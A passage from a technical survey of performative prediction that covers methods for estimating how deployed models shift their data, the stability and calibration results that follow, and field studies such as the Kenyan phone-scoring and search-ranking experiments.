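Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, reduce the noise by describing how records move. They assume that each record is z = φ(u; θ), where u comes from a fixed distribution and φ is a smooth function that can be inverted. (Mathematicians call the resulting distribution a push-forward.) For the location map z = u + Πθ, the second term of the gradient becomes

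Πᵀ E[∇_z ℓ(z; θ)],

which combines how far the records move with how much the loss changes when they do. The learner needs to know φ but can leave the distribution of u unspecified.

The estimator from Cyffers and colleagues can be much more precise than the reweighting estimator. They compare the two when the model predicts the mean of normally distributed records with d entries. If the model already equals the mean, the reweighting estimator has (d + 2)(d + 4)/4 times the variance of theirs, or 42 times for ten entries. Subtracting the best constant from the losses before reweighting lowers the ratio to 1 + d/2, or six times for ten entries.

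The coin doesn't fit this model, because its outcome can't move smoothly from 0 to 1. And the matrix Π is the slope that the learner doesn't know. Cyffers and colleagues also tried estimating Π by regression on the data from successive deployments. In simulations this worked almost as well as knowing Π, but they have no proof that the method converges.

Even an exact gradient may lead to a poor local minimum if the performative risk is not convex. Miller and colleagues guaranteed convexity by limiting the strength of people's response, while Cyffers and colleagues limit its direction. In their model, a linear classifier gives each person the score xᵀθ, and only people in the unfavoured class respond, by moving their features by Πθ. This adds θᵀΠθ to their scores. If Π is positive semidefinite, this term is never negative and is convex in θ. Losses such as the logistic loss are convex and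 increasing in these people's scores, so the performative risk is convex however strongly they respond.

A strong performative effect does not always make the optimum hard to find. Suppose demand is 10 − 2θ at price θ, so revenue is θ(10 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = 2.5. A seller who retrains takes current demand as fixed and concludes that the price should be as high as possible. But the true revenue curve has a single peak for any positive sensitivity to price, and a gradient method can find it if given the slope of demand.

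### Deploying nearby models on purpose

Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, measure the slope at each step by deploying two extra models for every parameter, one with it slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. They still assume a known family of distributions, but allow many families, including those for Poisson counts and yes-or-no outcomes.

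Comparing models on both sides of the point where the slope is wanted cancels much of the error from curvature. For the curved coin, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 give the slope at 0.5 exactly, apart from sampling noise. In general, the best achievable error in the slope shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many records, instead of the sixteen times needed with a one-sided comparison.

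The extra models also prevent a failure of PerfGD. If a forecaster with unlimited flips starts PerfGD at the stable forecast of 0.714, the ordinary gradient is zero, so the first steps leave the forecast unchanged and provide no information about the slope. Hamaguchi and colleagues simulated a problem with this feature. PerfGD and retraining stayed near their starting points, while the new method and a derivative-free method came close to the optimum.

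The drawback is the number of deployments. With ten parameters, each step takes 21 models, so a platform that can deploy a few dozen models a year could take only one or two steps in that time. Hamaguchi and colleagues also tested a version that needs fewer deployments because it updates the slope for one parameter at a time and reuses the others. This version did well in their simulations, but they did not prove a guarantee for it.

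The main method needs a number of records proportional to n^2.5/ε⁵ to reduce the gradient to size ε, where n is now the number of parameters. Derivative-free methods, which ignore the form of the loss and the distribution, have the same guaranteed rate, so the evidence that the main method is faster comes from the simulations. On a problem where the response was linear, the plug-in method was fastest. Hamaguchi and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to noise when the shift is small.

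### Slow responses

These methods compare data from different deployments, so their estimates can be wrong if people haven't finished reacting to a new deployment. Suppose the coin has settled at a probability of 0.65 under the forecast 0.5, and the forecaster switches to 0.6. The probability will eventually reach 0.68, but if only half the population has reacted when the forecaster collects data, it is 0.665. The measured slope is then 0.015/0.1 = 0.15, half the true value, and more flips make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. A forecaster who used this slope and adjusted the forecast until the estimated gradient was zero would stop at 0.773. Moving from the stable forecast to 0.773 achieves about 60 per cent of the risk reduction that moving to the optimum would.

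The forecaster could wait for most of the response to happen. If half of the remaining response happens in each round, 99 per cent of the total will have happened after seven rounds. But every model, even a bad one, would then need a seven-round wait.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, avoid the wait by estimating how the response unfolds. They replace D(θ) with a transition map, which takes both the deployed model and the previous distribution and returns the next distribution. For the slow coin it is

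pₜ = 0.5(0.5 + 0.3θₜ) + 0.5pₜ₋₁.

The immediate effect of the forecast is 0.15 per unit, and half of the previous probability carries over. Once the coin has settled at p*, another round leaves it unchanged. If b is the immediate effect and c is the share that carries over, the long-run slope therefore satisfies

dp*/dθ = b + c · dp*/dθ, which gives dp*/dθ = b/(1 − c).

For the slow coin, this is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, the correct slope. The forecaster can estimate b and c from rounds in which the coin is still adjusting. Izzo and colleagues use this idea in Stateful PerfGD, which regresses recent changes in the distribution on changes in the model and in the preceding distribution. The method also adds small random changes to the models so that the regression can separate the two effects.

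In one simulation, the data took 64 rounds to complete 99 per cent of their response, yet Stateful PerfGD came close to the optimum within 50 deployments. In a simulated spam problem, it needed only six deployments. PerfGD without the stateful correction found the same optimum but had to wait for the data to settle after each change.

When responses are very slow, the correction is sensitive to small errors in estimating c. If b is 0.03 and c is 0.9, the long-run slope is again 0.3, but a forecaster who estimates c as 0.95 will calculate 0.6. The guarantee is also weak. Its bound on the squared gradient falls only as T^(−1/5) after T deployments, so halving the bound takes 32 times as many deployments. The guarantee requires that the data settle to the same distribution under a given model, whatever their starting point.

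Izzo and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce the number of slopes the learner has to estimate. Most people respond to a summary such as a credit score, and few know the parameters behind it. If the learner knows which summary people respond to, it can estimate how the data change with that summary and use the chain rule to get the effect of each parameter. In their simulation, this made convergence faster and more accurate.

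### How certain is a retrained model?

A learner can find a stable model by retraining, without estimating the slope, but needs an estimate of the slope to work out how accurate the result is. In the original version of *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derive confidence regions for models that a learner retrains repeatedly on samples of n records.

Write G(θ) for the best fit to the data that θ produces. For the original coin, G(θ) = 0.5 + 0.3θ. After each round, the retrained model has a new sampling error, plus an inherited error because the previous model, which was itself slightly off, produced the data. The inherited part is approximately G′ times the previous error. If new sampling errors have variance s²/n, the variance of the total error, multiplied by n, follows

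Vₜ₊₁ = s² + (G′)²Vₜ,

and settles at s²/(1 − (G′)²).

With a slope of 0.3, the true standard error is only 5 per cent larger than one that ignores the inherited part. For a coin with probability 0.05 + 0.9θ, which has a slope of 0.9 and a stable forecast of 0.5, it is 2.3 times as large. A nominal 95 per cent interval that ignores the inherited part would then contain the stable forecast only about 61 per cent of the time.

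For models with several parameters, G′ becomes a matrix that depends on ∇log p(z; θ), the same feature of the map that appears in the performative gradient. To estimate it, Li and colleagues deploy one extra model per parameter in every round, with that parameter slightly changed. A firm might do this by charging slightly different prices in different local markets. Li and colleagues then use score matching to fit a flexible model of how the log density of the data changes with θ. This requires information about the map only near the deployed models, but the fitted model has to be accurate there.

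The regions cover the model that retraining with unlimited data would have reached after the same number of rounds. If widened to account for the remaining distance to the stable model, they cover that model too, but they don't cover the performative optimum. Both coverage results require a smooth map and a response weak enough for retraining to converge.

Gao and colleagues extended the method to repeated gradient descent. They tested it on synthetic data, on partly simulated data from an education study, and on a large-language-model router whose choices affect which responses it later learns from. Conventional confidence regions covered the best fit to the current data at close to the stated rate, but could cover the stable model much less often.

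### Stability without the map

A learner that needs only a stable model, and not a measure of the model's accuracy, does not need to learn even the slope. But a stable model may not exist. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the learner pick a model at random from a mixture. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data that the mixture produces. If the forecaster in the example starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains on all past outcomes, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571 and so on. Half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so no fixed forecast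 could have had an average loss below 0.25, and the average loss of these forecasts approaches 0.25.

Their general result uses no-regret algorithms, which choose a sequence of models whose total loss is at most slightly higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the next record, so it also holds against a population that reacts to the model. The proof has three steps:

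1. On the records actually observed, the T deployed models together lose at most R more than any fixed model, where R is the regret.
2. Each record comes from the distribution that its own model produced, so the differences between observed and expected losses average out.
3. Dividing by T, an equal mixture of the deployed models is within R/T of being stable.

None of these steps depends on any property of the distribution map, so the map can be discontinuous or its effects arbitrarily strong. A version of the result also holds when the data depend on the whole history of deployments, as they do when the population responds slowly.

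Ordinary online gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm for convex losses, but it may need about 1/ε² deployments to come within ε of stability, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. In later work on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo reduce this to about d log(1/ε), or 46 for a model with ten parameters, although the total number of records is still about 100,000. Each deployment rules out roughly half of the remaining alternatives that could improve on every model deployed so far. Once almost none remain, some weighted mixture of the deployed models is nearly stable. They also prove that when ε is at most 1/d, no method can use substantially fewer deployments in the worst case.

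If the loss is strongly convex and the response is weak enough, averaging the models in such a mixture gives a stable model. When the response is stronger, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even when one exists.

### Calibrated forecasts

A forecaster may want only to be right about the outcomes that follow a forecast. Forecasts of default are calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent forecast default. They are multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many groups. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to learn multicalibrated forecasts efficiently without estimating how outcomes respond to them. The method works for any such response, provided that features stay fixed and outcomes are bounded, and its error shrinks as 1/√n.

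The forecasts may have to be random. If the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 when it is higher, no fixed forecast is correct. But if the forecaster chooses between 0.5 and 0.501 with equal probability, the outcome is 1 half the time. Both forecasts round to 0.50, so an observer who sees only two decimal places would find no error. Perdomo thus removes the continuity requirement from the 1954 proofs by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, and gives a practical way to find such forecasts.

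### What these methods leave out

Retraining can converge to the model with the highest risk, as in the example from Miller and colleagues in the last section, and calibration doesn't prevent this. The steep coin has only one calibrated forecast, 0.5, and retraining converges to it. But its performative risk is

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.8(θ − 0.5)²,

which is highest at exactly that forecast. A forecast of 1 would make the coin land 1 with probability 0.95 and reduce the risk from 0.25 to 0.05. Perdomo proves that this can happen even with forecasts that are multicalibrated for every possible group. They can explain none of the variation in outcomes and still have the highest performative risk of any forecast.

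Randomising doesn't determine which stable solution the learner reaches. For the steep coin, an equal mixture of the forecasts 0 and 1 is also stable. Its risk is 0.05, while any single forecast would have a risk of at least 0.25 on the pooled outcomes. But a forecaster who retrains ends up forecasting 0.5, and the definition of stability doesn't favour the better mixture.

Knowing the local slope only partly solves the problem. At 0.5 the full gradient is also zero, because the risk is at its peak. A forecaster who starts at 0.51 and follows the true gradient will reach 1, and one who starts at 0.49 will reach 0. These two forecasts are equally good, but on a less symmetrical curve the starting point could determine whether the forecaster finds the optimum. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that finding the optimum usually requires exploring the entire map, even when the map is very smooth.

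Stability and calibration also don't determine what an untried model would do. The forecast 0.714 is stable and calibrated for all three coins compared at the start of the report, but switching to 0.875 would lower the risk for one coin and raise it for the other two.

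## What tests on real deployments have measured

The direct way to learn a distribution map is to deploy several models, let people react to each one, and record the resulting data. In February 2026, Kehrenberg and colleagues wrote that they knew of nobody who had done this. Their statement holds for whole maps, since none of the studies below recorded complete data under a range of fully deployed models. Several years before their survey, an experiment in Kenya came closest by recording how people behaved under a few published scoring rules. Other studies measured smaller pieces of a map, such as how many clicks a search result loses when it moves down one place.

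### Testing for any effect at all

The most basic question about the distribution map is whether predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences*, by Gower-Winter and Krempl, describes a test for this when both predictions and outcomes are yes-or-no. The tester assigns each person's prediction by a fair coin flip, waits for the outcomes, and compares the two groups with a chi-squared test.

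If the outcome occurs at rate a under one prediction and at rate b under the other, their estimate of the number of people needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where 3.84 is the value that the test statistic must exceed for significance at the 5 per cent level. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples N.

The formula gives the sample size at which average data would produce a statistic of exactly 3.84. Chance pushes the actual statistic above or below that value about equally often, so a test of this size would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detection takes roughly twice as many people:

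| Default rate with a low score | Default rate with a high score | People per group, from the formula | People per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 46 | 94 |
| 10% | 15% | 336 | 687 |
| 10% | 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 |
| 10% | 11% | 7,220 | 14,750 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "region of indistinguishability" for effects that are too small to detect with a given budget. Such effects can still matter. A bank that tested 1,000 people per group would detect a rise in the default rate from 10 to 12 per cent only about 30 per cent of the time, but on a million loans that rise would mean 20,000 more defaults.

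Detection is easier when predictions tend to be self-fulfilling. Suppose half of a bank's applicants would default if scores had no effect, and a wrong score changes the outcome for one in ten of the people who receive it. High scores then turn some repayers into defaulters, and low scores do the reverse, so the default rate is 55 per cent among people with high scores and 45 per cent among those with low scores. For these rates, the formula gives only 192 people per group.

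The test can miss effects that cancel out. If a high score raises defaults by 5 points among tenants and lowers them by 5 points among an equal number of homeowners, the overall default rate doesn't change. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore say that their test can detect an effect but can't establish that there is none.

Gower-Winter and Krempl compared the test with an older method, which tracks changes in the share of actual positives that a deployed model identifies. On public datasets with simulated effects, random assignment gave more consistent results with 10 per cent of the records than the older method with all of them. Only wrong predictions changed outcomes in those simulations, so an accurate deployed model produced little evidence of an effect. They had to reconstruct the older method from a written description, so their version may differ from the original.

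### Left and right on a shopping page

Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset collected to study this kind of effect, so they adapted the Open Bandit Dataset from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN. The shop had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of its page. The researchers treated left and right as the two predictions and a click as the outcome.

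In the men's data, the effect of position on clicks had a p-value of 0.014, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large 1.4 per cent of the time. In the women's data, the p-value was 0.87. These two p-values don't establish that the effect differs between men and women, although Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that position matters for men but not for women. If both estimates were equally precise, comparing them directly would give a p-value between 0.06 and 0.11.

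The test detected the men's effect in only 9 per cent of random samples of 10,000 records and 52 per cent of samples of 100,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effect negligible because the correlation between position and clicks was only 0.004, but correlations are always small when the outcome is rare. They give the click rate as about 0.05 per cent, but that would leave too few clicks for some of their other tests, and 0.5 per cent fits better. At that rate, a correlation of 0.004 means click rates of about 0.47 per cent in the worse position and 0.53 per cent in the better one. The better position therefore gets about 12 per cent more clicks, which might well matter to a shop.

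### Published rules in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested more than one part of a distribution map. They had paid 1,557 Kenyans to change their phone habits, to estimate what such changes cost people. Raising the payment for each text by one US cent led people to send about 25 more texts a week, and an extra cent for each weekend call to someone outside their contacts led to 1.2 more of those calls. Paying for missed incoming calls had no clear effect.

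Björkegren and colleagues then used the estimated costs to design scoring rules, which they tested on participants. A typical message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that the participant was a high earner. They randomly assigned each participant either an ordinary rule or one that accounted for manipulation, and randomly chose who would see the formula. The ordinary income rule added 0.6 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.4 cents for each outgoing text. The other rule deducted only 0.1 cents for each text, because texting is easy to change.

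The experiment provides a rare check on an estimated response, because Björkegren and colleagues had forecast how each rule would do once people knew the formula. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in dollars for the income rules, and for the rules for income, intelligence and phone activity together:

| | Ordinary rule, forecast | Ordinary rule, actual | Manipulation-aware rule, forecast | Manipulation-aware rule, actual |
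|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.66 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 3.66 |
| All three targets | 4.34 | 4.93 | 3.85 | 4.31 |

The forecasts were right about which rule was better in both rows, but less accurate about the size of its advantage. For income, the forecast advantage was $0.83 and the actual advantage was $0.21. For all three targets together, the forecast was $0.49 and the actual advantage was $0.62.

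The income comparison uses only 91 weeks of individual data under the ordinary rule and 74 under the other rule. If errors were independent and normally distributed, the difference of $0.21 would have a standard error of about $0.42. The pooled difference of $0.62, from 252 and 216 weeks of data, would have a standard error of about $0.30, which puts it about two standard errors from zero. Phone use also explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income, so manipulation could not have reduced accuracy by much.

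The changes in behaviour were noisy too. Compared with weeks without a challenge, people who saw the income formula made 12 more calls (standard error 9) and sent 16 fewer texts (standard error 15), both of which the formula rewarded. People who had to guess the formula made 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, but these changes could also be due to chance.

This experiment measured how features change when people know a rule, with incomes and intelligence scores kept as recorded in the enrolment survey. Extending the results to other rules depends on assuming quadratic costs. Björkegren and colleagues also assumed that paying for one behaviour doesn't change another, because their estimates of these cross-effects were too noisy to use. One estimate suggested that paying for missed outgoing calls led people to send more texts (p = 0.06).

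Most lenders couldn't run such an experiment, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict the responses. The costs implied by their predictions were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the experimental estimates.

### Rearranged search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) studied search engines without access to their algorithms. More than 80 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the results of each search in a randomly chosen way before they appeared. Over five months, the extension collected data on about 57,000 searches.

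On Google, swapping the top two results reduced clicks on the original top result by 42 per cent, and swapping the first and third reduced them by more than half. Adding advertisements or shopping boxes as well increased the reduction to 66 per cent, averaged over searches where Google normally shows such elements. The effect of ranking was larger on Bing but less certain, because participants made few searches there.

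The arrangements imitated the conduct in a 2017 antitrust case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for moving rival shopping services down Google's search results while showing Google's own in prominent boxes. Performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform can cause by choosing among a given set of actions. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt use their results as a lower limit on Google's performative power, because some untested arrangement might move more clicks.

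An older estimate for search advertisements is smaller. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study by Narayanan and Kalyanam in which an advertisement got 0.0233 clicks per display in the second slot and 0.0048 more in the top slot. Moving down one slot therefore reduced its clicks by about 17 per cent. The study used a regression discontinuity instead of random assignment.

The browser experiment measures how clicks depend on the arrangement of results a searcher sees, with everything else unchanged. It relies on random assignment and on the assumption that other people's results don't affect a searcher's clicks. If Google demoted a site for everybody, the site could rewrite its pages or buy advertisements, and searchers might learn to look further down the page. The experiment doesn't measure these responses, because a change in 80 browsers gave nobody reason to make them.

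The number of participants also limits precision. If the loss of clicks had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people, the average for 80 people would have a standard error of at least 1.7 points, however many searches each person made.

### Risk labels in Wisconsin and sales over time

Two other studies used ordinary records instead of experiments. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran an early warning system that scored students' risk of dropping out. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of data to compare students on either side of a cutoff between risk labels. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

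This design measures the effect of a label on students near the cutoff, assuming that nothing else changes abruptly there. That effect includes whatever schools did in response to the label. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and collected no systematic data on the help that students received. A small effect could therefore mean that schools ignored the labels or that they acted on them in ways that didn't help.

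Small effects are also hard to measure at a cutoff. Even a randomised comparison would need about 6,000 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in graduation from 80 to 82 per cent. A cutoff design would need at least that many students with scores close enough to the cutoff to be comparable.

The other study, by Cheng and colleagues, examined avocado sales using time series. It relies on outside shocks to measure the average effect of one period's recommendations on the next period's consumption, assuming that older history doesn't matter. Controlling for more history leaves fewer comparable cases, so the conclusion can depend on how much history the analyst includes. A standard error doesn't reflect that dependence.

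### When people affect one another

In the Kenyan and search experiments, only a few people faced each new rule or arrangement. The distribution map describes what happens when everybody faces the same model, which can be very different from what happens when only a few people do.

Suppose a main road always takes 25 minutes, while a side road takes 10 minutes plus 20 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. A navigation company has a model that sends drivers down the side road, and tests it on a random 1 per cent of drivers. Their trip takes 10.2 minutes, almost 15 minutes less than everyone else's. If the company then sends everybody that way, the trip takes 30 minutes, 5 minutes longer than the main road. The trial correctly measured the model's effect when it guides 1 per cent of drivers.

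Competition for limited help causes a similar problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that schools have finite resources, so helping one student may leave less help for another. If a school has 50 tutoring places and assigns them by risk label, labelled students may graduate more often than unlabelled ones while the total number of graduates stays the same. A comparison at the cutoff would count the whole difference as a benefit of labelling.

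Björkegren and colleagues also warn that people who are told a rule can spread it to the rest of the market. They never asked participants to guess the formula for a target after showing them a formula for it, but participants could still have talked to each other. Suppose that knowing a rule leads people to make ten more calls a week. If 40 per cent of the comparison group hears about the rule, the average difference between the two groups will be six calls instead of ten.

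A small trial can also miss what people would learn about a score only if it were fully deployed. Few people will study a score that affects one applicant in a hundred, but publishing advice about it becomes worthwhile when every lender uses it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Google search suggesting that more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score".

### Randomising groups and periods

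An experimenter can include these effects by randomising whole schools, towns or bank branches, so that everyone in a group faces the same model. The main cost is precision, because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes whatever the model does. If each group has m people, and the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same group is ρ, the experiment needs

1 + (m − 1)ρ

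times as many people. For schools of 200 students and a correlation of 0.05, this is about 11. An experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in dropout from 10 to 12 per cent would then need about 84,000 students in 420 schools, compared with 7,680 students if it randomised them individually.

Spillovers also have to stay within each group, but drivers cross town boundaries, and borrowers in every branch's area read the same websites. If towns are separate enough, the experimenter can vary the share of people who get the new model from town to town. Sending 10, 50 or 100 per cent of drivers down the side road would give travel times of 12, 20 and 30 minutes, which would reveal the congestion that the small trial missed. This requires even more towns, because each share has to be tested in several.

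If the spillovers reach everybody, a platform can randomise periods instead, using one model for the whole population in some weeks and another in the rest. But the comparison is biased if people respond slowly. Suppose half of the remaining response happens each week, and the platform switches models every week. Behaviour then moves between one third and two thirds of the way from one model's settled state to the other's, so the measured difference is a third of the true one. If the platform switches every four weeks and uses only the fourth week's data, it will measure 88 per cent of the true difference, but with a quarter as many comparisons a year.

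Even long periods under each model fail to separate the models' effects if people don't forget what they have learned. Borrowers who discover a trick under one model may keep using it after the bank switches back to the other, and the trick will then affect the data from both.

### A sample that has already reacted

A trial in one region also leaves open whether the rest of the population will react in the same way. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a German employment agency that tests a model in Bavaria. The model predicts who will stay unemployed, and the agency offers training to the people at highest risk, which helps some of them find work sooner. The agency then retrains the model on the Bavarian records and deploys it across the country, where people also react to it.

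A larger sample doesn't solve this problem if the sample and the population react differently to forecasts. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 without a forecast, and the forecaster announces 0.7. In the sample, people act in a way that raises the probability to 0.7, and the expected squared error is 0.21. In the population, people do the opposite and lower it to 0.3, so the error is 0.37. Rodemann and colleagues show that such opposite reactions are the worst case for generalisation. A model retrained on the sample drifts towards forecasts that come true only in the sample.

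Rodemann and colleagues derive a limit on the damage from the share of people in the sample whose data change after a deployment. They illustrate it with German labour-market records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 per cent. They calculate with 95 per cent confidence that a model retrained on the changed data has a loss on the original population at most 0.3 higher than its loss on the sample. This limit is loose because forecasting 50 per cent for everybody gives a total loss of only 0.69 on the same scale.

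Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of the 0.3, and the changes in the sample account for the other 0.29. If there were ten times as many job seekers and the same share of them changed, only the 0.01 would shrink.

These figures don't measure how job seekers respond to predictions. Rodemann and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, because applying the theory properly would require records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable. They fitted the model themselves. The 1,816 people include anyone whose record changed, whatever the reason.

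A second exercise, with 41,585 job seekers, simulated an agency that trains between 1 and 50 per cent of people, starting with those at highest predicted risk, under the assumption that everyone trained finds a job. The more people the agency trained in its trial region, the weaker the guarantee became for the retrained model's accuracy across Germany.

To extend the guarantee to a population that also reacts, Rodemann and colleagues estimate the share of people who will react from the share who did in the sample. From 1,816 changes among 60,147 people, they estimate with 95 per cent confidence that at most 3.1 per cent will react. This calculation assumes that the sample was drawn at random from the population. Bavarian job seekers are not a random draw from Germany, and their local labour market may offer them different opportunities after training.

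Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the first model, which the agency trained before anyone reacted, and using later samples only to estimate how many people react. The first model has the strongest guarantee because each round of retraining can add to the distortion. Data from several rounds can tighten the estimate of the share who react. If the shares in five rounds were 3, 3, 4, 3 and 7 per cent, the agency could use the average of 4 per cent instead of the maximum of 7. But if the last figure is high because job seekers are learning how the system works, the average will underestimate how many people react to the national deployment.
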